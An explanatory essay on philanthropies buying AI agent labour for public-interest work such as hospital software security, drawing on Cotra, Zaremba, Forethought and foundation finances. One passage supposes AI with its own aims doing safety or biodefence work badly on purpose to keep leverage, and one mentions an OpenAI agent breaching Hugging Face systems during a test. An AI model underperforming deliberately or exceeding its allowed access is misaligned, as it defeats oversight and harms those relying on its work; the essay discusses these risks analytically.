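# Using AI labour for public-interest and societal-resilience work

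## What an AI workforce for public purposes would be, and who could pay for it

An AI workforce for public purposes is a large number of AI agents that a foundation, a government or an AI company sets to work on problems that markets neglect, such as defending public services against hackers or preparing for pandemics. An agent is a program, built on a language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads files, writes and runs code, and uses the results to choose its next step. Some funders and researchers think philanthropies should buy very large amounts of this work, much as they now pay the salaries of researchers and charity staff.

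Suppose, as a first example, that a foundation pays for several thousand AI agents to check the software hospitals depend on: patient-record systems, scheduling tools, the code inside infusion pumps and scanners, and the free open-source libraries underneath much of it. The agents work in parallel, day and night, for as long as the foundation pays. Each one reads code, looking for flaws that an intruder could use. When it finds one, it attacks a sealed-off copy of the system to confirm that the flaw is real. Other agents draft a repair and try to break it, and a human maintainer of the software decides whether to accept the result. The hospital then has to install the new version, which may take longer than all the earlier steps combined.

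The foundation in this example buys AI labour, which is work done by running AI models, in place of human work or alongside it. A funder can pay for the text a model reads and writes, or rent computing time by the hour and run a model on it. An AI workforce is many agents running at once under common direction on a shared set of tasks. Running a trained model is called inference. Training, which produces the model, is a separate and very large expense that the foundation does not have to pay. Both use compute, meaning chips and the time to run them. Inference suits a funder with a great deal of money because it can be bought in almost any quantity, from an afternoon's worth to a billion dollars' worth, provided that someone has the chips and is willing to sell.

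The example is plausible. In December 2026 the strongest models, working alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But their abilities are uneven, and programming is among the things they do best, so the hospital software example makes the idea look somewhat better than it is. Having agents reform a hospital's staffing would be a harder test.

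Two ideas, public goods and societal resilience, explain why a foundation would pay for this work. A public good benefits people whether or not they pay for it, so markets supply too little of it. A repair to an open-source library fits this definition well, because it makes every hospital that uses the library safer, including those that contributed nothing. Repairing a flaw in a commercial records system fits less well, because the vendor has paying customers and therefore some reason to fix it. Societal resilience is a society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm, including harm that AI makes easier. Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, explained the idea in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) by comparing AI to the internet, which needed a cybersecurity industry to protect hospitals, banks and power grids. He argued that AI now needs "a parallel resilience layer".

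### Tools, specialised models and directed work

Talk of using AI for good often runs together three quite different ways of spending money.

The most familiar approach is to give charities AI tools. A funder pays for subscriptions, usage credits or training, and the charity's own staff decide how to use them. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy was already buying ChatGPT subscriptions and credits for a great many of its grantees. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a similar programme. In March 2026, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that Anna Makanju would lead work on helping nonprofits and other philanthropic institutions use AI. For a hospital, this approach would mean giving its IT department an AI assistant. The number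 of flaws the department repaired would depend on how many hours its staff could spare.

A funder can also pay for a specialised model, which is very good at one task and no use for most others. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold. The money goes into data, training and expert staff, and produces a lasting tool that anyone with the right problem can use. The OpenAI Foundation's plan to create and open up health datasets would supply data for such projects. A specialised model for hospitals might recognise insecure code very well but be unable to write the repair, test it or explain it to the maintainer.

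Directing a general AI workforce puts more of the responsibility on the funder. The foundation, or a body it appoints, picks the problem, divides it into tasks, buys inference from general-purpose models and is responsible for the finished work. The hospital needs no new AI skills to benefit from the repaired software, though it still has to install the repairs. Most of the money pays for running the models, so little remains afterwards except the finished work, but the same agents could start on water utilities the following month.

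These categories overlap. Agents working on pandemic defence would probably use specialised biological models, and a charity with enough credits and one gifted programmer could direct a small workforce of agents. The distinction still matters when judging evidence. A trial in which charity workers wrote reports faster with a chatbot is weak support for spending a billion dollars on agents that work with little human attention, and AlphaFold's success is weak support for funding either chatbots or agents.

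### Who has the money

The largest pool of potential funding belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but is legally separate from it. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation kept a 26% stake, just under Microsoft's 27%, as Gioino reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026). Taylor valued the Foundation's equity at about $130 billion at the time.

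Newer figures, from a tax filing that *The New York Times* obtained, put the Foundation's interests in the company at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) divides this into $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares. That makes the Foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

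By the spring of 2026, after a funding round that valued OpenAI at $852 billion, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel put the Foundation's stake at a higher figure, $180 billion, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI* (2026). That is about 21% of the company, so the Foundation's share had apparently shrunk since October while its value grew, as tends to happen when a company issues new shares to investors. All these sums are valuations of OpenAI stock, so the Foundation would have to sell shares or borrow against them to spend that money on computing time. A bad year for OpenAI would also cut the Foundation's budget for public work.

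The Foundation has spent much less. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held at the end of the year. The recipients' fields included technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). Taylor had already announced a commitment of $25 billion, about 15% of the year-end total, to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", but gave no date by which the Foundation would spend it.

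Grantmaking picked up in 2026. In a March update, Taylor promised at least $1 billion over the following year, spread across life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. By early December, IT之家 reported, the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. It has therefore met its target early in approvals but is still some way short in payments. Even $1 billion a year is only about 0.6% of the year-end holdings.

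Staffing may limit this work as much as money does. The Associated Press (2026) reported that OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba would run the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme and that Jacob Trefethen would come from Coefficient Giving to run health. In a later recruiting notice, the foundation described its team as still small and advertised more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations to build systems for giving at a scale new to philanthropy. The foundation has an obvious reason to be interested in AI labour, which could in principle absorb large sums without a matching number of new grantees, but it has few people to direct the agents or check their work. Its published plans are so far more conventional. Taylor's March update describes partnerships with research institutions, shared datasets, workshops and independent testing of AI models, but does not mention a directed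 AI workforce.

The second pool is the private wealth of people at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Most of that wealth is Anthropic stock, which founders and staff cannot sell freely before the company lists on a stock exchange, and probably not for some months afterwards. No one knows what it will be worth by then.

The field of AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophic harm, is tiny compared with these sums. Its nonprofits spend roughly $1 billion a year. Informal estimates from early 2026 suggest that donors might eventually have between $40 billion and $100 billion for AI safety, most of it from Anthropic. That would last 40 to 100 years at the present rate, but many of these donors think the important decisions about AI will come much sooner, so there is a search for other work to fund.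 Safety research and societal resilience overlap but are not the same, and donors who have set money aside for safety research have not necessarily agreed to fund resilience work such as hospital software.

AI companies could also contribute AI labour instead of money. They own or rent the compute and have the newest models first, so they could reserve part of their own inference for public work. The leading companies already say they will use AI to help make later AI safe. However, Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra for 80,000 Hours, noted that none of them had committed to a figure for how much AI labour they would redirect from making AI more capable to protective work when the critical period came.

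### Where the idea came from

An early version of this proposal appeared in *AI Will Transform Philanthropy, Too*, a Bloomberg column by the economist Tyler Cowen (October 2024). Cowen expected that individuals and very small groups would soon be able to run "entire think tanks, research centers or businesses" by directing AIs, and argued that philanthropists should find and support people with a talent for this. Nobody had a good way to measure that talent, but Cowen counted this in the proposal's favour, because commercial investors would avoid so uncertain a bet and a foundation could take the risk. The column also urged donors to buy good AI systems for schools and other institutions in very poor countries. A municipal office in Kenya, for example, might use one as a translator, lawyer and occasional medical diagnostician. The column therefore combines two of the approaches described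 above, tools for institutions and work that a few people direct, without separating them.

Cotra shifted the emphasis from the people who direct AI to the cost of running it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, which Wiblin recorded on 20 October 2025, Cotra said that more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money paid for human salaries. If AIs became better than most human grantees in a few years, most of the money might instead go to API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) or to renting chips to run models directly. This view drew on Cotra's forecast that the world might be heading for an intelligence explosion, in which AI automates AI research and progress becomes much faster. Cotra used the name "crunch time" for the possibly short period when AI is already speeding up that research but is still under human control. By default, it might last about a year. Cotra wanted society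 to use AI labour during that period to defend against biological and cyber attacks, make AI safe and improve collective decisions, and wanted foundations to be ready to pay for some of it.

A reader who finds the forecast implausible can still accept a good part of the proposal. If agents can already repair hospital software, a foundation may want to buy their work now, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows. The forecast adds urgency and a reason to consider spending billions of dollars.

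Eight days after the recording, OpenAI announced its reorganisation and the Foundation had its $130 billion, which made the discussion less hypothetical. In April 2026 Patel offered $20,000 in prizes for short essays on one of four questions about AI, partly as a way to find a research collaborator. In one question, he cited the Foundation's $180 billion and the Anthropic founders' pledge, and observed that nobody seemed to have a concrete plan for using such sums to make AI go well. He asked entrants to imagine that they were running the Foundation today: "what exactly would you do? And when?" They had to recommend a specific strategy in no more than 1,000 words, because naming an important cause left open "how you convert money to impact".

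The contest drew more than 600 essays across the four questions, and the winner wrote about physical infrastructure to protect against airborne disease. Manifund's *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting* presents the organisers' favourite answers from a parallel prize. Like Patel, they had asked what systems might manage "the coming torrent of funding" from Anthropic and OpenAI.

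Pathways AI's *Thoughts on the OpenAI Foundation*, an edited version of an entry to Patel's contest, comes close to proposing that the Foundation buy AI labour. Pathways AI is concerned that poorer countries may find it harder to catch up with richer ones as AI erodes the value of low-skill office work, and that their governments will have to adapt faster. It proposes an "AI Catch-Up Facility", with capital from the Foundation, development finance and the governments themselves, to subsidise AI for public administration. The facility might start with tax and customs, where automation could both reduce corruption and raise revenue. The AI would not be tied to one company's models, even though the Foundation's wealth consists of shares in one AI company.

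The proposal is concrete, as Patel asked. It names a buyer, a kind of work and a result that a finance ministry could check in its own accounts. But the governments, not the Foundation, would presumably decide what the AI did each day, so the facility would fall somewhere between handing out tools and directing a workforce. Its success would also depend on customs officials, some of whom may profit from the present system.

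## The argument for directing AI labour at problems that markets neglect

A hospital with old software is unlikely to outbid a bank for AI labour, and so is a customs office in a poor country. The case for a foundation stepping in starts from that fact and has five premises:

1. AI can do a growing share of the work on important problems.
2. Left alone, AI labour goes to whatever customers pay for and to building better AI.
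3. Defence, shared knowledge and services for poor people therefore get too little of it.
4. Someone with money or compute can change the split.
5. The change comes early enough to matter.

The claim about AI's growing share is the easiest to accept, though that share varies greatly between problems. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) observe in *Public Data for Health* that AI has begun to add new knowledge in fields where people can verify a breakthrough without collecting new data, such as parts of mathematics. They expect many of the remaining advances against disease to need more real-world observations as well as better models. A funder who buys AI labour may therefore get a finished result for a mathematical problem, but for Alzheimer's disease may get a faster analysis of data that someone still has to gather.

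### Cars, computers and the police

Cotra, who has since joined METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, gave a full version of the argument in the interview with 80,000 Hours. It begins with earlier technologies. Cars made carjackings and drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. Computers gave criminals something to hack, but also gave defenders automated monitoring and tools that search for flaws. People who worry about a new technology tend to picture in detail how criminals could use it and forget that defenders can use it too.

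Cotra therefore wants to redirect as much AI labour as possible in crunch time from improving AI to protecting people. Some of it would go to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems honest, steerable and motivated to help people, with each generation of models helping to align the next. Other AI agents would look for flaws in power grids and weapons systems and repair them before attackers with similar models found them. AI could also help detect new pathogens, develop medical countermeasures and, given capable robots, manufacture protective equipment faster. For collective decisions, AI might search the vast range of possible policies for ones that many people like, or find terms that rival governments could both accept.

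Cotra admits that the comparison with cars is weakest on time. Police forces had decades to adapt to cars, whereas crunch time might last a year or two. The plan needs at least six months in which AI is very useful and still controllable, and people have to notice that this period has begun. If AI went from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, nobody would have time to redirect its labour. The plan would also fail if the models of that period were very good at AI research but poor at everything else.

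Unlike a patrol car, an AI system might also have aims of its own. Wiblin suggested that this would undermine alignment research more than other protective work, because the AI would be helping to design controls on itself. Cotra disagreed, arguing that a system that wanted power might want to keep the option of threatening people with a bioweapon, so it would have just as much reason to do biological defence badly. This seems right, so a funder can't avoid the problem of untrustworthy AI by choosing a less sensitive cause. People have to either check the work, which slows it down, or trust systems that may not deserve it.

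### The scale from 0% to 100%

Cotra expects that without a deliberate push, companies will use AI labour to make the products and services people want to pay for. Society now spends only a small part of its income on biological and cyber defence, and even less on moral philosophy. A leading company might also use AI labour to gain enough power to challenge a government. Cotra calls this strategy evil but does not rule out that a company would try it. Even if a company means well, a rival can catch up if it holds back alone.

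Cotra describes the choice as a scale based on the percentage of the world's AI labour that goes into making AI stronger, including making more chips and more AIs. The default in crunch time is close to 100%, and a complete pause in AI development is 0%. Intermediate levels are also possible, although arguments about pausing tend to treat it as all or nothing. At 60%, for example, models would keep improving while a large AI workforce worked on defence. Society could also steer the improvement so that models got much better at biological defence without becoming uncontrollable.

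Cotra would like the whole transition to take ten years or longer instead of one, but she would prefer gradual progress to a ten-year pause followed by a sudden jump. Redirected AI labour also gives people a way to use the extra time a slowdown provides.

The figure of nearly 100% is a guess about a future period. Today paying customers use a good deal of AI labour, so labour that isn't used to strengthen AI may be used to write advertisements rather than to protect people. A foundation therefore has to care about how the rest of the labour is used, as well as about the percentage used to strengthen AI.

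Cotra illustrates how the plan could fail by imagining a company whose AI labour equals that of 100,000 very capable people, only 100 of whom work on safety. That might still exceed the company's previous human safety staff, but it is 0.1% of the total. If the company raised the share to 10%, 10,000 would work on safety, a hundred times as many, and the workforce making AI stronger would shrink by about a tenth, from 99,900 to 90,000.

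The table extends this arithmetic on the assumption that all other AI labour goes into stronger AI and that progress is proportional to labour, which is certainly too simple.

| Share working on safety | Human-equivalents on safety | Human-equivalents on stronger AI | Time to make 12 months' progress in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 99,900 | 12 months |
| 1% | 1,000 | 99,000 | 12.1 months |
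| 10% | 10,000 | 90,000 | 13.3 months |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 24 months |

A hundredfold increase in safety work seems well worth a delay of less than six weeks. However, Cotra also expects the leading companies to be within about a month of each other when crunch time begins, so even a delay that short could put the leader behind. This helps explain why Cotra thinks the most likely reason for the plan to fail is that companies don't redirect much labour, rather than that alignment proves too hard.

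Diminishing returns would shrink both the gain in safety progress and the delay. If progress grew with the square root of labour, a hundred times as much safety labour would produce ten times as much safety progress, and the delay would be just under three weeks. The trade still looks good for society, and the company could perhaps make it without losing its lead.

### What customers don't pay for

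AI labour goes to work that someone will pay for. Defence should get too little of it where the people at risk have little money, or where most of the benefit goes to someone other than the buyer. But market allocation doesn't by itself show that defence is neglected. Banks, for example, pay a lot for security because they bear the losses when it fails.

Cyber defence has both kinds of customer. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba notes that many large companies can spend heavily on securing their own systems. Zaremba expects the OpenAI Foundation to concentrate on important organisations with fewer resources, which will find it much harder to deploy AI defences quickly. The hospital in the earlier example is one of these organisations.

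Zaremba, who runs the Foundation's resilience programme, writes that "no general purpose technology ever made itself safe." Economists use the term for inventions that reshape a whole society, and Zaremba's examples are fire and electricity. Fire warmed people and cooked their food, but it also burned down their cities, and over time societies added fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station began to supply Manhattan with electricity in 1882, electrocutions and fires caused public panic, and some cities debated whether to abandon electricity. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and the National Electrical Code made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch, and public investment brought it to communities that the market had neglected.

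He expects the capabilities that make AI useful to make it dangerous too. Tools that speed up biological research could make it easier to create a harmful pathogen, and a model that writes code could help someone attack critical infrastructure. Society took millennia to build resilience to fire and decades to build resilience to electricity, but AI is advancing within years.

The history supports deliberate investment in safety, but it is weaker evidence that markets won't provide it. One of Zaremba's own examples, the testing body Underwriters Laboratories, grew out of the insurance business, where companies had a commercial reason to prevent fires. Engineers, inspectors and legislators also made electricity safe with little use of electricity itself. Zaremba argues for paying for defence, while Cotra argues for using the new technology to provide it. A foundation that buys AI labour for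 defence needs both arguments. When Zaremba wrote, the OpenAI Foundation had acted mainly on his argument and was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants to organisations.

Shared knowledge is a clearer case of a shortage. Mahajan and Trefethen announce more than $125 million in grants for health datasets, some of which might otherwise never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. One recipient, OpenADMET, will create open data and blinded competitions to test whether AI can predict how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules. Mahajan and Trefethen hope this will make drug development more predictable. A drug company that paid for such data and published it would help its competitors, so it has good reason to keep the data private or not collect it at all.

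Markets neglect poor people's needs because poor people have little purchasing power. Klinova, who leads work on AI for humanitarian and development action at UN Global Pulse, argues for a deliberate, large-scale effort to build AI tailored to the needs of lower-income countries, together with the communities it is meant for. She says this effort should accompany wider access to existing models and redistribution of the wealth from AI.

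Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, is more doubtful. In *What do increasing AI capabilities mean for global health and development*, it warns that the constraints AI is most clearly set to relax may not be the ones that hold back long-run development. AI could improve health and agriculture and still leave a country worse off if it weakened institutions or stopped people moving from farming into better-paid work. So even if markets undersupply AI labour for the poor, supplying it may not be the best way to help them. For example, a foundation could subsidise an excellent AI crop adviser for farmers whose main problem is a corrupt ministry, which the adviser wouldn't fix.

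### Speeding up neglected fields of research

Some research has hardly any customers. To address this, MacAskill and Davidson of Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, propose "differential intellectual development" in *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* Funders would direct AI systems that do research to speed up chosen fields. The candidates include biological defence, information security and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside AI models). They also include two "armchair" fields, population ethics (how to value futures containing different numbers of people) and social choice theory (how to combine many people's preferences into one decision).

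The idea is related to differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2002. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) defines it as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety. AI labour adds the ability to direct researchers. A foundation could reassign 10,000 AI agents to social choice theory in an afternoon, but it can't easily persuade 10,000 chemists to take up the subject, and most of them would need years of training.

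Armchair fields look especially suitable for AI labour because they need no laboratories or patients, but many of their results are hard to check. Cotra lists moral philosophy among the subjects AI may not be much good at by default, since developers train models most easily where success is quick to recognise. The best place to begin is probably the mathematical part of each field. Both social choice theory and population ethics contain theorems showing that no rule can satisfy a set of attractive conditions at once, and a funder can have such a proof checked. Arguments about which condition to give up are harder to check, and a thousand AI-written papers on that question might not bring philosophers any closer to agreement.

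### Palfrey's case without catastrophe

A reader can reject every forecast of AI disaster and still want philanthropy to direct AI at public problems. John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, a large American grantmaker, makes such a case in *Future Problem-Solving* (2025), which expressly sets existential questions about AI aside. He argues that AI, open data and fairer ways of giving could together help societies solve complex problems much better than they do now, but that private markets alone won't bring this about.

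Palfrey's main example is climate change. Governments and donors now choose among policies that affect energy, farming, transport and other sectors, with costs and benefits that fall on different people. He imagines a public system, perhaps decades away, that would rank possible solutions by chance of success, cost to each community and time required, and identify the people best placed to carry them out. A similar system could show how climate policy interacts with nuclear security. More nuclear power might cut emissions but raise the risk of accidents or weapons proliferation, while a warming climate might drive people from their homes and increase the risk of war between nuclear powers.

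Translation is the example closest to current practice. In many African countries the official language is English, but large parts of the population can't speak it, which keeps them out of government services and the formal economy. The Masakhane project uses AI for translation and vocabulary in African languages. People who speak a small language and have little money are a poor market, but the benefit to them could be very large. Google and other technology firms support similar work, so the market has not entirely neglected the problem, but Palfrey worries that companies may keep the resulting datasets for themselves.

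Palfrey also draws a lesson from the 1990s, when American policymakers left the internet largely to the companies commercialising it. In his account, promises of self-regulation failed and a few firms ended up with the power. He wants philanthropy to pay for open data, research and a stronger voice for civil society before AI follows the same pattern.

This argument for an AI workforce is weaker than it looks, because the climate system would give advice and someone would still have to act on it. Palfrey concedes that a single system of this kind might be dangerous, and that states would distrust a "black box" built by the richest countries. He also criticizes technology companies for presenting technical fixes as answers to social problems, and most of the spending he proposes would go to people and institutions.

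Still, the essay's argument, unlike Cotra's, does not depend on AI being more dangerous than the internet. Even if it isn't, good translation for people who can't use their own government's services is worth buying. Large funders have started similar projects. In *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, the OpenAI Foundation announced a programme to apply advanced AI to communities' current problems. It and the Rockefeller Foundation have also offered $50 million to help cities improve public services through AI.

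### Who can change the split, and how soon

The simplest way to redirect AI labour is to pay for it, but AI companies can also give it away. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes OpenAI's September 2026 commitment of $1 billion to subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical support for people who defend essential services. The pledge covers more than AI labour, but it shows that a company with compute can make a large commitment to customers who might not pay full price.

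Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) suggests cheaper methods. A funder can collect examples of good work for training models, or build a test that lets developers see whether an automated negotiator is improving. It can also build a usable product around an existing model, or persuade the people who control compute to reserve some for important applications. Anyone can do most of these without waiting for others to agree, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires the consent of many parties.

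Outsiders have much less influence over the labour that AI companies use internally, which is where Cotra's scale matters most. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised the idea of a law requiring companies to spend half their compute on safety. Cotra replied that regulators would have to decide what counted as safety research and perhaps send auditors to ask each team what it was doing, and that few regulators had the expertise. An agreement between companies to spend 50% each would probably raise antitrust problems. She would rather see each company raise the share steadily as its models improve, because large organisations are bad at sudden changes. The OpenAI Foundation, unusually, controls an AI company and could press for such a schedule from the inside. For now, changing the split will mean buying AI labour or making it more useful for most foundations.

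A foundation that buys AI labour may also shift how that labour is divided by less than the amount it buys. If compute is scarce, the foundation's agents may displace another customer's agents. The foundation wants this if the other customer was making advertisements, but it is a loss if that customer was a medical laboratory. If compute is plentiful, the purchase adds to the total amount of AI labour and gives the AI company revenue that it can spend on training stronger models.

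Forethought's authors doubt that anyone could bring an important application forward by decades. A funder may gain a few months at most for an application that already attracts investors, though the gain might be a year or more for a neglected one. When AI is improving quickly, a few months can be enough to change which of two abilities arrives first. The world is in a much better position if screening that catches orders for dangerous DNA spreads three months before models that can help design a pandemic virus than if it spreads three months after. By contrast, getting better software to a tax office three months early only gives the office three more months of using it.

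The premise therefore matters most for defence, where arriving late can make the work worthless, and least for public services. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* adds a political reason for haste, arguing that people should expand the use of AI for good while they still have some control over it. How much a foundation should spend now also depends on investment returns and future models.

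### Whether cheap AI would reach these problems anyway

The price of a given AI ability tends to fall, so a project that is expensive today may be routine in two years. By then a hospital might be able to afford to repair its own software, and a foundation that had already funded the repair would have spent a lot on something that was about to happen anyway.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) divides this objection into three parts. Investors may already have taken the best opportunities. A foundation's spending may displace private investment, so that progress returns to its earlier path when the grants stop. Or automation may make the foundation's work trivially easy for someone else to repeat later.

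All three are plausible for popular products but less convincing for work that no one has a commercial reason to buy at any price. An unpaid library maintainer may not have time to review repairs even when the repairs cost nothing, and a village with no customers for translation software won't gain any just because computing gets cheaper. Markets also take time to respond, perhaps a year or two, and a foundation that demonstrates the value of an application may bring investors in sooner.

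Where the objection is right that markets would eventually solve a problem, a foundation should count only the benefits of solving it sooner. If it pays $10 million for repairs that hospitals would have bought for $1 million two years later, it spends an extra $9 million on two years of protection. That is worthwhile if the flaws would have caused $10 million of harm a year, but not if they would have caused $2 million a year. The figures are invented, but the calculation rules out a good deal of well-meant spending, particularly on tools that companies are already competing to sell.

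AI labour may also not be cheap at the critical time. Cotra points out that in crunch time a company might value its chips so highly for training the next model that outsiders could hardly afford them. The hospital could then face a higher price in the same year that new attacks made the repairs urgent.

### Whether progress helps attackers as much as defenders

A model that finds flaws in hospital software for defenders can also find them for criminals. If AI strengthens both sides equally, directing more of it at defence may seem only to keep defenders level with attackers.

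Equal ability doesn't produce equal results, though, because attackers and defenders differ in money, timing and the kind of work they have to do. A criminal group may be able to afford a capable model when a rural hospital can't, and a subsidy would then help the hospital. Defenders also gain from going first, because once a maintainer repairs a flaw, attackers can't use it against any hospital that installs the new version. But attackers need only one flaw that somebody has left open, and each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed. Defenders therefore have to repair flaws early, get the repairs widely installed, and keep searching for new ones. A foundation that pays for finding many flaws but not for repairing them could make matters worse if the list leaks.

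Biology is less favourable to defenders, because an attacker might use AI mainly for advice and design, while defenders have to manufacture and distribute physical goods, which AI speeds up less. This is one reason to favour defences that work against many pathogens, including unknown ones. Zaremba gives protective equipment and indoor air cleaning as examples, and Cotra would start stockpiling well before crunch time because stockpiles take so long to build.

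OpenAI's cyber programme also shows why some people distrust this argument. When the company pledged $1 billion, it was already under scrutiny because one of its agents had breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during a test in July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that OpenAI and other technology firms were warning of more AI-enabled attacks soon. A critic could reasonably say that OpenAI is subsidising protection from a danger it helps to create, and that developing its models more slowly would also protect hospitals.

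That is a good argument against using defensive grants to justify racing ahead, but a poor one against the grants themselves, because a hospital can't slow OpenAI down and needs the repairs whichever company's model the attacker uses. Forethought thinks a sensible portfolio includes slowing dangerous work, but considers this less promising than speeding up protection. Slowing a technology sets its advocates against its opponents, and other investors may replace the ones who withdraw.

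A foundation could still do harm if its defensive projects accelerated AI in general. Forethought thinks this risk is very small for something like an automated negotiation tool. Such a tool might speed up AI progress by attracting investment, but it would also slow progress by drawing talented people away from other AI work. The risk is greater when a foundation automates a field of research, because the methods may carry over to research on AI itself. A funder who thinks faster AI progress is dangerous should weigh that risk against the project's benefits, and might reasonably pay for the hospital repairs but not for a general-purpose automated scientist.

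## How a foundation would buy AI labour and check its work

Suppose the OpenAI Foundation decides to spend $1 million on repairing hospital software. It first has to turn some of its OpenAI stock into cash. Its staff choose a job that agents can do, find a company willing to sell them a good enough model, and write the instructions. The agents then work for days or weeks. Someone has to check the results and pass the good ones to the software's maintainers. The AI may be one of the smaller expenses, because skilled people still do most of the work of choosing the job, checking the results and handing them over.

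### From salaries to inference

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that inference might replace salaries as the main use of grant money. If that happens, funders will still want roughly the same things, such as research, policy analysis and advocacy, but they will buy more of them from AI.

The foundation has to know when to switch, and for which kinds of work. Cotra wants funders to push their grantees to automate their own work and to check repeatedly how far they get. She would separately track strategy research at Forethought, technical safety research at groups like Redwood Research and Apollo, and policy work, because AI might become good at one of these long before the others. Once it does, the funder should be ready to spend much more on that kind of work.

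A funder could test AI labour on ten jobs that a grantee finished last year, giving agents the same starting material. The grantee's staff would grade the AI's work and the human work without knowing which was which, and record how long each piece took to correct. Blind grading matters because staff whose salaries depend on the result have a reason to grade the AI's work harshly.

The results might also change what a funder supports. Cotra suggested that if AI turned out to be very good at mathematical research, a funder could shift its technical grants towards more mathematical projects, because it could get much more done there. AI has since become very good at mathematics, so a funder could take this advice today. The danger is that it ends up paying for work that agents do well but that has little value, such as correct proofs of theorems nobody needed.

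Cotra would also account for AI spending separately, so that Open Philanthropy's staff could see what share of its giving went on AI for grantees and whether that share was rising in line with AI's abilities. If crunch time were six years away, they could ask whether inference was on course to be a large part of spending by then. A funder that spends 1% of its grants on AI would have to nearly double that share every year to reach 50% in six years. The share is a poor target, however, because wasted credits raise it and falling prices lower it, so the accounts should also show how much usable work the money bought.

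The approval process is harder to fix. At Open Philanthropy, a fairly junior member of staff would usually find an opportunity and write it up for a manager, who then persuaded someone more senior. A grant could pass through two, three or sometimes four layers of approval. Cotra said that nobody would trust a junior employee to start a billion-dollar purchase, and that she did not know what would replace this process. The organisation, now Coefficient Giving, is on track to give away about $2 billion in 2026, according to The Next Web, and half of that is a single allocation to global health charities. A $1 billion purchase of AI labour would equal everything else it gives this year.

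Wiblin thought that a funder in this position would hesitate, because its leaders would fear spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing to show for it. Cotra agreed, and described two ways the moment might arrive. In the easier one, AI has already automated much of the funder's own work. Its AI team has the equivalent of 1,000 people instead of 45, and everyone there knows from daily experience how good the models are. In the more worrying one, AI is excellent at mathematics, safety research and some kinds of manufacturing but still makes bad mistakes in grantmaking. So even though the time has come, the funder's staff have no first-hand reason to believe it.

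The OpenAI Foundation, with its small team and long list of vacancies, looks closer to the second case. It could address the problem by buying in stages, spending $1 million, then $10 million, then $100 million, and writing down in advance what each stage has to achieve before the next begins. Inference suits this approach because a buyer can stop on any day, unlike the funder of a half-built laboratory. But if each stage takes two months, the foundation would reach the billion-dollar stage only after six months, half of the year that Cotra thinks crunch time might last. It would therefore have to complete the small stages before crunch time begins.

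### Whether anyone will sell

A foundation that has decided to buy AI labour may still be unable to get the model it wants. Cotra suggests that the company with the best model may refuse to sell it, or may charge more than the foundation can afford.

A company far ahead of its rivals would have a reason not to sell its best model. It could keep that model for its own research and sell a weaker one that was still slightly better than anything else on the market. It would lose some profit but might gain enormous power. Close competition makes this difficult, since investors want revenue and customers can go elsewhere. Cotra therefore expects that anyone who can pay will be able to buy AI labour at the start of crunch time. She is much less sure about later, because a small lead can become a large one when each advance speeds up the next.

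In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale for a different reason. The model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave access for defensive work to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote. A token is a small chunk of text, often a short word or part of a longer one.

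Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, including some in healthcare, power and water. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so money alone was not enough to get access. A rural hospital has little chance of qualifying, but the company or nonprofit that maintains its software might. A foundation that wanted to help the hospital would have done better to pay for engineers at such an organisation than to ask for access itself.

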